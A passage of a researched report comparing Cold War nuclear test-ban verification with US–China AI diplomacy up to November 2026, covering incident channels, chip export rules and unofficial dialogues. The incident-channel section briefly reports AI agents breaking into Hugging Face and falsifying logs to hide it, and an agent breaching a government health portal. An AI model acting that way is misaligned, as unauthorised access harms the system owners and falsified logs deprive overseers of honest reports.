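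Both sides claimed to accept the memorandum. Zorin and Dean record that the Soviet Union would consider it "a basis" for negotiation, while the United States and Britain would consider it "one of the bases". In the subcommittee on testing, the Soviet representative accused the West of interpreting the document to fit its old positions, according to a United Nations record. The United Nations record of a later meeting shows that a delegate asked him when he had ever shown any willingness to negotiate on it.

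The American delegation was also less than candid. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, sent in May 1962, says the delegates had given the impression of "seriously exploring" the plan while taking care not to accept anything that contradicted the American position. They had also turned the debate into an East–West quarrel over what the text meant, which deterred the eight sponsors from giving a definitive interpretation. The delegation warned that this tactic would fail if the Soviets produced a draft treaty based on the memorandum, because Washington would then have to respond to actual terms.

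According to a United Nations record of the subcommittee, the eight told the conference that they were offering new thoughts, not a complete blueprint. Their vague wording made it easy for both powers to say yes without changing their positions. A more precise text might have forced an answer, but one or both powers would probably have rejected it at once.

The memorandum still had some effect. Britain's Sir Michael Wright said the gap between the two sides was narrow and the memorandum should bridge it, according to another United Nations record. That autumn, a speaker in the General Assembly said the sponsors' text had not been used quite as they intended but had "certainly unfrozen the situation", according to the United Nations minutes. In November, a committee of the Assembly approved a proposal from 37 countries to suspend testing, along with an American and British text that called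 for "effective and prompt international verification", according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Assembly could thus endorse both a suspension and verification without settling how to reconcile them.

By early 1963, the dispute over a nuclear test ban had narrowed to the number of on-site inspections. Washington wanted at least seven a year, Moscow would allow at most three, and they never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It did not ban underground tests, the only kind that seemed to need inspectors, and these continued.

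### Seismic stations and unofficial scientists

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) argues that the American side chose this figure mainly because it would hardly disturb its own weapons programme. Nixon had first proposed 100 kilotons, but his defense secretary insisted on 150. The United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990, although both countries said they were observing it.

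Sweden proposed that scientists work out how to monitor a complete ban on nuclear tests without waiting for governments to agree on one. The Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts in 1976. Its members came from both alliances and from neutral countries, and they were to design a worldwide exchange of earthquake data that would also reveal nuclear explosions. Because the group had no authority to negotiate a treaty, governments could let its work continue through the tensest years of the early 1980s with little political risk.

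The group also tested its designs. In a 1984 trial, 37 countries exchanged data from 75 stations. Larger and more automated trials followed in 1991 and 1995, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted much of the resulting system. The treaty has never entered into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The monitoring network operates anyway and has detected all of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

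Another group of states tried to speed up progress by offering to do the monitoring. The leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania formed the Six-Nation Initiative in 1984. Greece was a NATO member, so the group cut across the usual blocs. In 1985 they offered to help verify a pause in nuclear testing, and in August 1986, at a summit in Mexico, they presented a plan to send their own experts to American and Soviet test sites. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, welcomed the offer, but President Reagan did not, and the experts never went.

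Gorbachev had less to lose, because the Soviet Union had already begun a testing moratorium in August 1985. It offered to make the moratorium permanent if the United States joined, but the United States declined, and Soviet testing resumed in February 1987. The Reagan administration regarded nuclear tests as necessary, so even perfect monitoring by the six countries would have answered only a lesser objection.

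American and Soviet scientists had more success when they didn't wait for both governments to agree. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three temporary seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Moscow, which had treated foreign monitoring on its territory as spying in 1962, now allowed Americans to run instruments near one of its most secret sites. At first the stations had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record because of the moratorium. But they gave seismologists their first measurements of how well seismic waves travel through the rock there, and showed that Moscow would let foreigners in.

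The American government was slow to follow. When members of Congress proposed in 1987 that the US Geological Survey install twelve stations in the Soviet Union, the White House rejected the idea, while criticising seismologists for having no data from there. An earlier plan had also failed. American negotiators proposed a station in the Russian city of Obninsk in 1979, and the Soviets accepted a few months later, but by then the United States had restricted technology exports in response to the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan and decided it could no longer supply the equipment. In 1988 an American university consortium and the Geological Survey set up a permanent joint programme with the Soviet Academy, which planned about 20 stations in the former Soviet Union and a similar number in the United States that would send data to Russia.

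van der Vink and Paine tell most of this story, and Paine worked for the NRDC, which later sued the American government over test data. Their account of the administration's motives therefore comes from one side of the dispute. The technical part of it is easier to check.

### Measuring a 150-kiloton explosion

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield in two steps. They measure the strength, or *magnitude*, of the waves that reach distant stations, then convert the magnitude to a yield with a formula based on past explosions of known size:

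*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

Here *M* is the magnitude, *q* is the yield in kilotons, and *A* and *B* are constants. The correction is needed because hot rock deep under the Nevada test site weakens the waves, while the rock under Kazakhstan lets them through. A Soviet explosion therefore looks larger than an American one of equal size. In 1965 the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

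If the correction is too small, a country that obeys the treaty can appear to violate it. Suppose, for illustration, that *B* is 0.75 and explosions in Kazakhstan register 0.3 magnitude units higher than they would in Nevada. If analysts subtract only half of that difference, they overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.15/0.75), or about 1.6, and report a lawful 150-kiloton test as 238 kilotons. In 1977 the scientific panel advising the US Air Force's monitoring centre did recommend a correction about half as large as the data suggested, so as not to underestimate Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

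The two countries had planned to settle the question by exchanging the true yields of some past tests, but only after ratifying the treaty. Some senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted the yield estimates. The data that would have improved the estimates therefore didn't arrive until June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect.

The administration also described the uncertainty in a misleading way. It said seismic methods were accurate to within a factor of two, so a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. That is possible, but the chance that a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less is only about one in 40. If the errors are independent, the chance that two such tests would both measure 150 or less is about one in 1,600. The same uncertainty could also make a small violation look like a large one. Half of all tests exactly at the limit would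 measure above it, so a single reading slightly over 150 kilotons is weak evidence of a violation.

Analysts could have reduced the random error by measuring several types of wave. Combining *Z* independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of *K*, gives a result accurate to within a factor of *K*<sup>1/√*Z*</sup>. If *K* is 2, two methods give a factor of 1.6 and three give 1.5. Some of these waves are weak at long range, which was a good reason to want stations inside the Soviet Union.

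Reagan preferred CORRTEX, a method that measures an explosion's yield at close range. Engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the weapon and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield.

| | Seismic stations | CORRTEX |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Waves in the ground, often thousands of kilometres away | The shock wave, about ten metres away |
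| Access required | None from abroad, or the host's permission for stations inside the country | A hole beside the weapon, drilled in advance |
| Accuracy | Within a factor of 2 with one wave type and no calibration, and about 1.3 with calibration and nearby stations | Within a factor of 1.3, for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar rock |
| Main sources of error | Local geology | Position of the cable and the weapon, and the type of rock |
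| Detects secret tests | Yes, if they are large enough | No |
| Nevada test, 1988 | 140 kilotons | 155 to 163 kilotons |

The last row comes from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each country let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear tests. Several dozen Soviet scientists watched the Americans use CORRTEX, Washington's favoured method, in Nevada in August, and American scientists went to Kazakhstan the following month. CORRTEX put the yield of the American test above the legal limit, while distant Soviet seismic stations put it below. The Soviet news agency TASS reported these results. The American ambassador to the testing talks said the yield was clearly below the limit.

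The result is weak evidence against CORRTEX. If the true yield was 140 kilotons, even the higher reading was only 16% off, well within the accuracy that CORRTEX's supporters claimed. The seismic figure also came from Soviet state media. Better evidence comes from four Soviet explosions whose yields Soviet scientists published in 1989. A station in Norway had measured all four to within 30%, about as well as CORRTEX was supposed to. Four explosions are a small sample, but the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had reached a similar conclusion in 1988.

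CORRTEX's greater weakness was that it worked only if the host announced a test and let someone drill a hole beside it, so it could never help verify a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan official, wrote in 1988 that some in the government saw this as an advantage, since time spent on CORRTEX would delay a ban. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the main obstacle was the American wish to keep testing, and that the agencies judging whether a ban could be verified were themselves opposed to one. Gaffney's statement and the White House's refusal of the twelve stations support their view. The two powers eventually agreed on protocols that used both methods, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously in 1990.

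### What non-alignment won and lost

The Non-Aligned Movement hoped to influence the great powers through moral authority, but its response to Soviet nuclear testing damaged that authority almost immediately. The Soviet Union resumed testing as the Belgrade summit opened in September 1961, and the assembled leaders criticised it only mildly. *Belgrade The Conference of Non-aligned States*, a pamphlet on the summit, calls this a "dismaying double standard", though it also credits the leaders with wise decisions on many other issues. A government that claims to judge both sides by the same rules loses much of its influence once one side thinks it favours the other.

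Non-aligned states did better when they had something the great powers needed. In the 1960s Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but they needed those countries to agree. The non-aligned members of the Geneva committee asked for something in return, and in 1965 the UN General Assembly adopted their principle that a treaty should contain "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations".

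The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 reflects that bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted international inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology and were promised help in developing it, and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to negotiate "in good faith" on disarmament. Mexico proposed much of the language on both concessions.

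Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors could check whether a country was diverting nuclear material, but the nuclear powers' promise to disarm had no deadline and no inspectors. The non-aligned states had asked for specific steps, including a complete test ban, and for guarantees against nuclear attack, but the treaty contains neither. India, one of the eight states that wrote the 1962 memorandum, considered the terms discriminatory and refused to sign. It exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

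When the Non-Proliferation Treaty's first 25 years ran out in 1995, its members had to decide whether to extend it, which gave the non-aligned states another chance to bargain. They obtained a commitment to finish a test-ban treaty by 1996, a deadline the negotiators met. But the members also made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, so the non-aligned states could no longer threaten to let it lapse.

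The movement had much less success with technology in general. From the 1973 summit in Algiers onwards it campaigned for a "New International Economic Order", in which poorer countries would get foreign technology on easier terms. One aim was a binding code of conduct, negotiated under the UN Conference on Trade and Development, that would have banned common licence conditions, such as a requirement to buy parts from the licensor or not to export the finished goods. Governments held six negotiating sessions between 1978 and 1985 but never adopted a code. Industrial countries wanted voluntary guidelines and disagreed with developing countries about whose law would govern the contracts. A decade later the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property instead required stronger patent protection.

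Bargaining power probably explains the difference between these two campaigns better than diplomacy does. A country could threaten to build a bomb, and some were capable of it, but it could not force a foreign company to license a patent cheaply, and most developing countries had little to withhold in exchange. Private ownership added to the difficulty, because developing countries were asking Western governments to concede terms that their companies controlled.

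Technical skill also gave non-aligned states influence. Sweden had no nuclear weapons and few votes to trade, but it had good seismologists, and the Group of Scientific Experts outlasted several rounds of failed diplomacy. Its work was useful to both sides, and neither had to make a concession first. Middle powers that want a part in AI verification could likewise develop and test methods before the United States and China have agreed to use them.

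### How far the nuclear comparison holds for AI

Anyone in the world with a seismometer can record a nuclear explosion near the 150-kiloton limit. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal. The nearest equivalents are chips and large data centres, which inspectors can count, but a finished model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. The nuclear case is most useful for rules about chips and least useful for rules about what people do with models after training.

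Even limits on things that inspectors can count may stop mattering as technology changes. Missiles became more accurate during the 1970s and 1980s, so militaries had less need for very large warheads, and a limit on large tests restrained them less. A cap on training compute would likewise restrain developers less as algorithms improve, but AI changes faster than missiles did. The threshold treaty took 16 years from signature to ratification, and the Group of Scientific Experts worked for 20 years before a treaty adopted its system, while Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by months. If negotiators took even three years to agree on an AI limit, it might no longer cover the systems they were worried about.

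Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in ownership. The American and Soviet governments owned their nuclear weapons and could open a test site by order. Private companies develop most frontier AI, so a president who promised inspections would have to impose them on competing firms. The seismic stations of 1986 suggest that private groups can sometimes act before a reluctant government does, but the NRDC brought ordinary scientific instruments and had no secrets to protect. An AI company that invited Chinese engineers in would expose its most valuable property, and its government could forbid the visit.

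PALs make warheads safer without making them more powerful, whereas many AI safety methods, such as RLHF, also make models more useful. RAND therefore treats the PAL case as a warning as well as a precedent.

Historical examples also tend to be biased toward successes. The PAL speech and the seismic stations are easy to find because they worked and people wrote about them, while offers that a government quietly turned down leave fewer traces. Ding guards against this by including refusals, but all four of his cases concern nuclear weapons and have the United States as the potential donor. Coe and Vaynman, who looked at arming more generally, found that states seldom agree to limit it at all.

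In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries agreed to ban biological weapons, in a treaty with no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with thousands of staff, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. Western governments suspected a programme but could not confirm its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989. AI laboratories are more like those institutes than like nuclear test sites, because the same rooms, equipment and people can serve civilian or military projects.

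## The record of US–China talks on AI, 2023 to November 2026

The United States and China have agreed only to talk about AI, to warn each other of incidents, and to keep people involved in certain military decisions. They have not signed treaties with numerical limits like those between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two governments usually publish separate accounts of the same meeting, and some commitments appear in only one account.

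| Date | Step | Where the commitment appears | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Government talks in Geneva | No joint text | One session, with no second round |
| 16 November 2024 | People keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' summaries | Not withdrawn, and impossible to check |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Beijing summit agrees on a government dialogue on AI | A Chinese statement, but not the American fact sheet | Talks followed in September |
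| September 2026 | First AI dialogue inside the trade consultations | A Chinese announcement | Took place, without a published text on AI |
| 25 September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Separate American and Chinese lists | Channel not yet working in mid-November |
| 19 November 2026 | People stay involved in major military actions | An American television interview | No written statement |

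### Geneva and Lima, 2024

When President Biden and President Xi met in California in November 2023, they agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials from the White House, the State Department and China's foreign ministry met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two delegations issued no joint statement and did not meet again before Biden left office.

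Presidents Biden and Xi achieved a little more themselves when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their summaries of the meeting. They gave up little by agreeing to this, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch a nuclear attack. The statement also does not cover AI that detects an incoming attack or recommends a response, although a president with a few minutes to decide might depend heavily on such advice.

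### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Official talks on AI resumed only in May 2026, according to IANS's *Washington voluntary safety pact leaves tech giants to police their own superintelligence*. Trump visited Beijing that month. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

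The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases and the reopening of China's market to American beef, but does not mention AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent did discuss AI, though in narrower terms, saying the countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit*. Since talks did follow, the omission is better evidence that the White House gave AI low priority than that the Chinese claim was false.

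### The September agreement in two versions

On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept the proposal. According to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026), China's commerce ministry later said that this eighth round of trade consultations included the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism.

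Xi then visited the White House, where he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports. Late on 25 September, the White House published the American list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) sets out the American list's wording on AI. Xinhua published the Chinese list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the next day.

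| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

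The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for AI far beyond human ability. IANS reports that on 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term in official correspondence and other non-statutory documents, and gave his science adviser 60 days to submit wording for a legal definition. If that definition covers only very capable systems, the channel described in the American text would be narrower than the one in the Chinese text. For now the difference seems to be mostly one of wording, because the texts otherwise contain the same commitments.

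The governments disagree more seriously about what the dialogue is for. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wanted the United Nations to play the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. The two sides can still exchange warnings, but they would find it much harder to turn the dialogue into a body that makes rules.

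The two governments share more ground on misuse. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to use the dialogue to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*. Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent's possible topics include uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

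### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and later said that no major military operation should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

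These versions differ in scope. Suppose a commander orders an attack and drones then choose their own targets. A person launched the operation, which satisfies Bessent's last version, but the drones' choices seem to violate the first. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi promised for nuclear weapons, since an officer who has five seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved in the decision without necessarily controlling it.

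The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. According to Xinhua, as relayed by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This describes what the countries should do, and it could apply to civilian as well as military uses of AI. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. Bessent may have described a real understanding between the presidents, but outsiders cannot tell exactly what Xi accepted.

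Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have tried to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. He wants the United States and China to define which decisions humans must make, because commanders under wartime pressure may otherwise come to rely on machine recommendations. Neither account of the Shenzhen meeting includes a list of such decisions.

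It is also unclear whether the promised November round of the AI dialogue took place. In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said the United States had begun the work by establishing the dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. VOA reports that people briefed on the preparations told Reuters before the summit that other planned talks would cover misuse. Reuters, Global Times and VOA describe the presidents' exchange on AI at the summit but do not mention a separate session. The presidents may have raised the topic themselves in place of a working-level round, or officials may have met without publicity.

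### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an American company's AI agent gets into the computers of a Chinese port during a test. For a useful warning to reach Beijing:

1. The company has to notice and tell the American government.
2. The government has to decide that the case is serious enough to report.
3. An official has to send the warning to a Chinese counterpart who is on duty and knows what to do with it.
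4. Both governments have to trust that the other won't exploit what they share.

Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, described all four requirements to VOA. By mid-November the governments had announced little about how they would meet any of them.

Reporting incidents promptly may be harder than it sounds. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack began on 11 July, but the company did not establish until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. A duty to report at once would not have helped during those nine days, because OpenAI did not know it had anything to report.

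American law is also patchy. The voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September creates no enforceable federal requirements, as IANS notes. California law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but to a state office rather than a federal one. China is probably further ahead on reporting, since its AI regulations already include some reporting duties.

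Experts set the threshold differently. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's test, but probably not Chan's. Australia has also said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. That case falls outside a US–China channel, but the same breach in a Chinese ministry would meet Triolo's test even if it caused no serious physical or economic harm.

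A low threshold for reporting incidents would produce frequent notices and reveal more about each country's laboratories. A high threshold might delay the first warning until after the damage, when the affected country may already suspect an attack. The governments could have technical staff exchange notices of minor incidents and use a faster channel for dangerous ones. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. She distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but in the first hours the affected country may not know which has occurred.

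The governments have also not said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Contact has relied largely on senior officials calling each other directly, according to Reuters sources cited by VOA. That is a weak arrangement for dealing with a fast-moving AI agent, since Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter. A duty officer with technical training could at least start blocking the intrusion while senior officials were asleep.

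Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A reply can reveal secrets just as a notice can, for example by showing which Chinese systems the agent entered. To support its claim that the intrusion was an accident, Washington could provide the internet addresses the agent used and the times it connected. Chinese engineers could compare these with their own records, and neither side would need to discuss how the model works. This would confirm what happened, but it wouldn't prove that the intrusion was unintended.

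Military hotlines show another weakness, which is that a government can cut off contact to show anger just when a misunderstanding is most dangerous. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but they used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* for getting used to talking before an emergency.

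The two militaries are working on their own crisis agreement, and China's September list includes a commitment to conclude it as soon as possible. Their working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The governments will have to decide which communication line to use when an AI agent enters a military network, because two sets of officials with different information could easily send conflicting messages.

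### Chip controls and their reversals

American chip policy changed several times as these talks started and stopped. After the controls of 2022 and 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip that it could legally sell in China. In April 2025 the American government halted H20 sales by requiring a licence, then allowed them again in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance on the measure that the controls use.

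Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that China had placed few orders, The Straits Times reports. He attributed the low number of orders to China's efforts to build its own chip industry, which he judged many years behind. Beijing had also discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025. If Chinese demand stays low, offering to relax the limits on sales will give Washington less leverage in negotiations.

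A Chinese company that can't buy enough chips can rent them in a third country. The American rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to close this route. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of 750.

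The limit still allows substantial projects. At full speed, 750 H100s could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about five months, using Shavit's figures for the chip. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a customer can't avoid it by splitting a job among them. It also covers chips already installed, if a data centre later starts using them for such a customer.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the restriction on remote access as a significant shift, because the Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion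 Rule, which the government had never enforced.

The Commerce Department scheduled the rule to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, Global Times reports, but the meeting went ahead and both leaders praised the relationship. Keeping chips out of the AI talks seems to have protected the talks so far. China's grievance over chips remains, and it was already one of the main subjects in Geneva. Wang Yi said after the September visit that "fairness" between the countries means not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). American officials openly want to keep their lead, and chip controls are one of their main tools.

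### Copied models, speed and trade officials

American officials also accuse Chinese organisations of copying American models. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a memo by Kratsios before the summit described "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. One method that worries American developers is *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's answers to large numbers of questions. Distillation doesn't require the original model's weights, so protecting them better doesn't prevent it.

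In July, intellectual property was near the top of the planned agenda for the September summit, according to Asia Times (2026), but the Chinese list of results does not mention it. An agreement would be hard to enforce, because an answer obtained for copying a model looks much like any other answer. The dispute also discourages joint technical work, since an American company that believes a Chinese laboratory copied its model has reason not to show that laboratory how it tests the next one.

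Neither government has offered to slow its AI development. At the APEC summit Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reports, though he added that "we have to be careful". Xi called for safety cooperation at the same summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His position is friendlier to governance than Trump's, but he did not offer to limit Chinese development. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times argued in July that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the race, and that more American restrictions would only make China more self-sufficient. Bessent calls an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

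Bessent leads the talks for the United States, usually opposite Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles trade for China. This arrangement creates a further difficulty, because Bessent is responsible both for discussing shared dangers with China and for restricting its computing power. WilmerHale notes that the Commerce Department described the November chip rule as written "by and at the direction of" Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council.

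This arrangement has some advantages, because trade officials meet often, have their presidents' attention and can make decisions that technical experts cannot. But they can also exchange AI promises for concessions on tariffs or farm purchases, as happened with the H20 and magnets, and a trade dispute may interrupt the AI talks. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Comments on the new chip rule close nine days later, so the two governments may negotiate both subjects at the same time. Staffing the incident channel with technical experts based in existing safety institutes or new regulatory bodies, as Triolo suggests, would give it some protection from these risks.

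### A ceiling or a first step

VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship can support. He reasons that because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, the United States wants to protect its lead and China doesn't want to agree to anything that would lock it into second place. The models of closely matched racers support this view, at least when both sides fear defeat more than disaster.

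McGuire also thinks dialogue can help the two governments understand the dangers and build confidence. Others are somewhat more hopeful. Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could become a foundation for later cooperation, although she expected no breakthrough in November. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic short-term goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

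The record since May supports McGuire's limit more than hopes of rapid progress. In six months the governments agreed to talk, held a first discussion and announced a channel that was still not working in mid-November. They have published nothing on testing models together, restricting a type of system or checking each other's claims. But the present talks have continued through new chip restrictions, whereas the Geneva talks ended after one session. The confidence-building view will be easier to judge once the channel is in use, especially if it survives a serious dispute over Taiwan or trade.

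### Unofficial dialogues and their influence

Experts discussed many of these questions before their governments did. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. Officials in Washington and Beijing knew about the meeting.

The best-known series on frontier AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. Its founding participants included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his Chinese colleague Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Early meetings produced increasingly specific proposals:

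- At Ditchley Park, the scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.
- In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. These included copying or improving itself without human approval, and carrying out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses.
- In Venice in September 2024, they called for international agreements on emergency preparedness and for research into verification.

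Participants at a fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, called for red lines that governments could verify. The cyberattack red line and Chan's threshold for an incident channel both depend on serious harm.

It is difficult to show that these meetings changed policy. Two months after the Beijing statement, 16 AI companies, including one from China, promised at a summit in Seoul to define risks they would consider intolerable. This resembles the statement, but Anthropic had already published thresholds of this kind in 2023. The incident channel resembles the Venice proposal, but Bessent suggested it two months after the Hugging Face attack, which is a more obvious cause. The United States, Britain and France had also promised in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, so Biden need not have got the idea from an unofficial dialogue.

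The clearest links are through people such as Yao and the governance scholar Xue Lan, who both attended the dialogues and took part in the body that China launched in February 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Xiao, who proposed emergency contact points between the two governments, works at the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings. Such people can explain a foreign proposal to their own officials in familiar terms. Their access may also mean that they repeat what their governments already want, and it is unclear from the published statements which way the influence ran.

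### Other rival pairs

No other pair of rival powers is publicly known to have a comparable AI channel. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963, and in 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange warnings about cyber incidents through the centres they already used for nuclear notifications. The United States used that link in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in its election, so a channel meant for accidents can also be used to make accusations. The two countries have no similar arrangement for AI, although Xi called for regular high-level exchanges when he, Trump and Russia's leader met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Global Times. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, even in years of severe tension. Each promises not to attack the sites on the other's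 list, and the exchange requires no inspectors and reveals little that the other side could not learn elsewhere.

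## Research ties, opinion surveys and simulation exercises

American and Chinese researchers have worked together on AI far more than their governments have. They co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in the decade to early 2025, more than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). The count comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. Britain and Australia, China's next most frequent partners, were far behind.

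### Joint papers on AI

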